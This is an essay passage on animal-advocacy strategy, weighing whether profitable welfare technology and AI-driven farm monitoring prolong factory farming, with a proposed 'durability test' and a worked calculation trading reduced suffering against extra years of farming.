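Some reformers now develop products that improve welfare and also save farmers money, which strengthens the worry that reforms could prolong farming. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) is a critique of this approach. Its main example is Frontier Husbandry, a charity that was hiring staff to run a commercial broiler farm. The charity would buy day-old chicks, raise them for six weeks, send them to slaughter and sell the meat, and donations would pay for experiments that a farmer wouldn't risk. Other groups invest in companies that sell farmers monitoring software. Collectively Gary, whose founder also signed the open letter, thinks donors are helping to modernise the industry they want to end.

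AI is central to the dispute because it could let farms keep more animals with fewer workers. The phrase "Factory Farming 2.0" comes from the Shrimp Welfare Project, which used it in 2025 to warn about automated, very intensive fish and shrimp farms. Its co-founder Aaron Boddy said it "just seems unavoidable" that AI will make farming more intensive, but he hopes the same technology can monitor shrimp individually and improve their lives. *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026) reports that new systems can detect pain in farm animals, but that critics expect them to strengthen the industry more than they improve it.

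Collectively Gary replies that "unavoidable" is a claim about who has power, not a fact about the future, and that advocates who treat it as a fact help make it true. The warning is fair, but Boddy's prediction has some support. Two 26-storey buildings in the Chinese city of Ezhou already produce 1.2 million pigs a year without help from any animal charity.

The essay proposes a "durability test", which a project fails if it makes the industry last longer, whatever it does for the animals inside. Profitable welfare technology probably fails. Cage-free rules may pass, since producers complain about the cost, but a company that has just paid for new aviaries will want to use them for decades. So the test doesn't rule out every reform that the open letter rejects.

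It also leaves out how much less the animals would suffer while farming lasts. Suppose factory farming will last another 30 years, and a technology would halve each animal's suffering but keep farms going for ten years longer. If the number of animals stays the same, total suffering falls from 30 years' worth at the present level to 20 years' worth (40 × 0.5). Halving the suffering is worthwhile unless it more than doubles the time that farming has left. If the technology removes only a tenth of the suffering, an extension of about three and a third years cancels the benefit. Anyone who expects farming to end soon should therefore be much warier of such technology than someone who expects it to last for centuries.

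Nobody has good estimates of these delays, and some donors find even the short-term evidence too weak. *Animal welfare has an evidence problem*, posted in June 2026, is by a donor who looked at shrimp stunning, cage-free reforms and alternatives to animal products, found limited support for all three and stopped giving to animals. The evidence about moral circles is even weaker, so it would be odd to reject the hour estimates for hens as too speculative but fund or oppose cage-free campaigns because of their effect on the far future.

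The delays matter more because values might become fixed. If that happens while most people still regard raising animals for food as normal, ten extra years of farming could do far more harm than calculated above. But laws that already entitle hens to some space might also be a better starting point than no laws. In a January 2026 comment on *How to compare theories of change in animal welfare?*, Tristan Katz observed that advocates don't usually explain what corporate campaigns are supposed to achieve over such long periods.
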